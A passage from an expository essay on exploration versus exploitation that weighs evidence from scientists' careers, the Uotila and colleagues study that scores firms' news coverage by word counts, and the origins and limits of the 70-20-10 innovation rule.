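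Liu and colleagues found that the topic scientists eventually focused on was less likely to be the one they had explored most recently, or the most cited or most popular of those they had explored. This suggests that they weren't just continuing with their latest topic or the one doing best at the time. Scientists also tended to explore in small teams and exploit in larger ones, as the clinic manager might plan the new rota with two nurses but need the whole staff to introduce it.

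Murdock and colleagues scored what Darwin read, while Liu and colleagues scored what people produced, which may explain Darwin's apparent contradiction of this sequence. In the years before the *Origin*, Darwin read widely while concentrating on one large work about species. A measure based on his writing could therefore show exploitation in the same years that his reading shows exploration.

Trying a new field can also set people back. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who applied for a PhD in a new discipline were less likely to get a place, and that those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. Those who enrolled were also no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work, so March's point that variable results can be an advantage when only the best result counts doesn't seem to apply here.

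Some of the disadvantage of changing discipline comes from how other people judge the move. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. This evidence is only suggestive, because applicants with such a contact may also have been better prepared. Changing discipline is a much bigger step for a scientist than moving between related topics, so these results don't contradict the findings on hot streaks.

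### Scoring firms by their news coverage

Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, come closest to estimating the best share of exploration from real records. They studied 279 large American manufacturing and information technology firms from 1989 to 2004, using 258,513 Reuters news items with a firm's name in the headline.

A program counted words from March's two lists. Exploration words began with roots such as "search", "risk", "experiment" and "innovat", and exploitation words began with roots such as "refine", "efficien", "production" and "implement". A firm's exploration share for the year was its number of exploration words divided by its total from both lists. The researchers excluded misleading matches such as "Internet Explorer", "PlayStation" and "executive".

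They measured performance with Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts. It is high when investors expect the firm to do well, so it can reflect exploration that has yet to earn any money. After accounting for the firm's previous Tobin's Q, its size, its research spending and other factors, they estimated that in an industry with average research spending, an exploration share of x changes Tobin's Q by

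0.321x − 0.221x²

This curve rises and then falls, as March's argument for balance would suggest. The article doesn't state where the peak is, but the formula puts it at 0.321/(2 × 0.221), or about 73%.

| Exploration share, by words | Estimated effect on Tobin's Q |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.066 |
| 50% | 0.105 |
| 73% | 0.117 |
| 100% | 0.100 |

According to these estimates, one year at a 50% share lowers a firm's Tobin's Q by only 0.012 compared with the best share, and even a year at 100% lowers it by only 0.017. Because Tobin's Q carries over strongly from year to year, the effects would eventually be about six times as large for a firm that kept the same share indefinitely. The difference between 50% and 73% would still be only about 0.07.

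Uotila and colleagues conclude that the best balance depends on the industry, but in their formula the best share of exploration is almost the same in every industry where the curve has a peak. This is because the part of the formula that varies with research spending also peaks at about 73%. The industry does affect how much the balance matters. Exploration makes little difference where firms spend little on research, and much more where they spend a lot.

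The estimate of 73% is very uncertain. The evidence that performance falls at high levels of exploration is weak, because the squared term is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. If its coefficient were −0.16 instead of −0.221, which is well within the margin of error, and the other coefficient stayed the same, the best share of exploration would be 100%. The data give stronger evidence that some exploration is better than none than that too much is harmful. Uotila and colleagues report that about 80% of the firms explored less than the best amount, which fits March's argument that exploitation tends to displace exploration, but that figure depends on the same uncertain estimate of 73%.

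The share of a firm's words that are about exploration is also not the share of its activity that is exploration. To check their method, the researchers had people read news articles about 14 firms and classify what the firms were doing. These classifications had a correlation of 0.52 with the word counts, which is reasonable but far from perfect. Articles about exploration contained 4.5 exploration words and 1.6 exploitation words per thousand, while articles about exploitation contained 1.5 and 3.0. If the articles are all the same length and the Reuters news is similar, a firm with equal numbers of both kinds of article would have an exploration share of 57% by words. To reach 73%, about 96% of its articles would have to be about exploration.

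Some of the words are also misleading. In one of the paper's examples, two companies plan to share microchip designs to "reduce the risks and costs" for customers, and "risks" counts towards exploration.

The link between exploration and performance could have other causes too. Investors read the same news that the researchers scored, so they may value a firm highly because it sounds innovative, whether or not the innovation works. Success may also allow a firm to experiment more. Uotila and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect using firms' earlier results, but the standard check on this approach gave a score of exactly 1.00. A score that high usually means the model has too many variables for the check to detect a problem. However, they got similar results from a version with fewer variables and from performance measures based on company accounts.

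### Where the 70-20-10 rule comes from

Managers often hear that a firm should devote 70% of its effort to its main business, 20% to related areas and 10% to entirely new ones. Exploration makes up 10% of this effort if only the new areas count, or 30% if the related areas count too.

An early source is Google's *2004 Founders' Letter*, in which Sergey Brin says that he and Larry Page use the 70-20-10 rule. Google's core business was web search and advertising, and its related areas included the email service Gmail. Brin argues that additional resources have diminishing returns in almost any undertaking, so a company shouldn't put everything into its main product. This is a good reason to spend something on other projects, but it doesn't explain the choice of 70, 20 and 10, and the letter contains no data comparing this split with any other.

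*Google Reveals Its Product Formula* (Hicks, 2005) reports that Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, told financial analysts that the formula came from Brin's calculations. Schmidt called it "roughly the right answer for us". Google found that the formula was close to what it was already doing, so the rule partly described how a fast-growing company already worked. A year later, Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* still gave 70% as the target for search and advertising.

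The best-known evidence for the rule comes from *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by the consultants Nagji and Tuff (2012). They studied industrial, technology and consumer goods companies, and reported that those that divided their innovation activity in roughly these proportions typically had share prices 10% to 20% higher, relative to their earnings, than similar companies. The article doesn't say how many companies they studied, how they classified each project or how wide the margins of error were. The correlation also doesn't show whether the split made companies successful or successful companies could afford it.

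Nagji and Tuff's percentages divide up innovation, so even their 70% goes to improving products, such as new packaging for biscuits, whereas Google's 70% covers all its effort on search and advertising. A company could follow one version of the rule while being far from the other.

Nagji and Tuff also report that the returns from innovation are the reverse of the 70-20-10 spending split, with 10% coming from core projects, 20% from related ones and 70% from entirely new ones. If the same companies followed that split, each dollar spent on new areas would have earned 49 times as much as each dollar spent on the core. This ratio is probably a misleading reason to spend far more than 10% on new areas, because the figures come from high performers, whose risky projects are more likely to have worked. The article also cites a study in which up to 99% of mature companies' attempts to enter new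 businesses failed.

Nagji and Tuff say that 70-20-10 is an average, not a "magic formula". They describe a technology company for which 45-40-15 made sense, and a leading consumer goods company for which 80-18-2 did. They also expect young or struggling companies to take more risks. With so many exceptions, the rule is most useful for prompting managers to check where their money goes.

The 10% or 30% in this rule can't be compared directly with the 73% from Uotila and colleagues, since the rule's percentages are shares of resources and the 73% is based on counts of words in the news. None of these figures can be used to decide how the clinic manager should divide an afternoon, because a large company can pay for a hundred risky projects at once and rely on the few that succeed, while the manager may have time to try only one.
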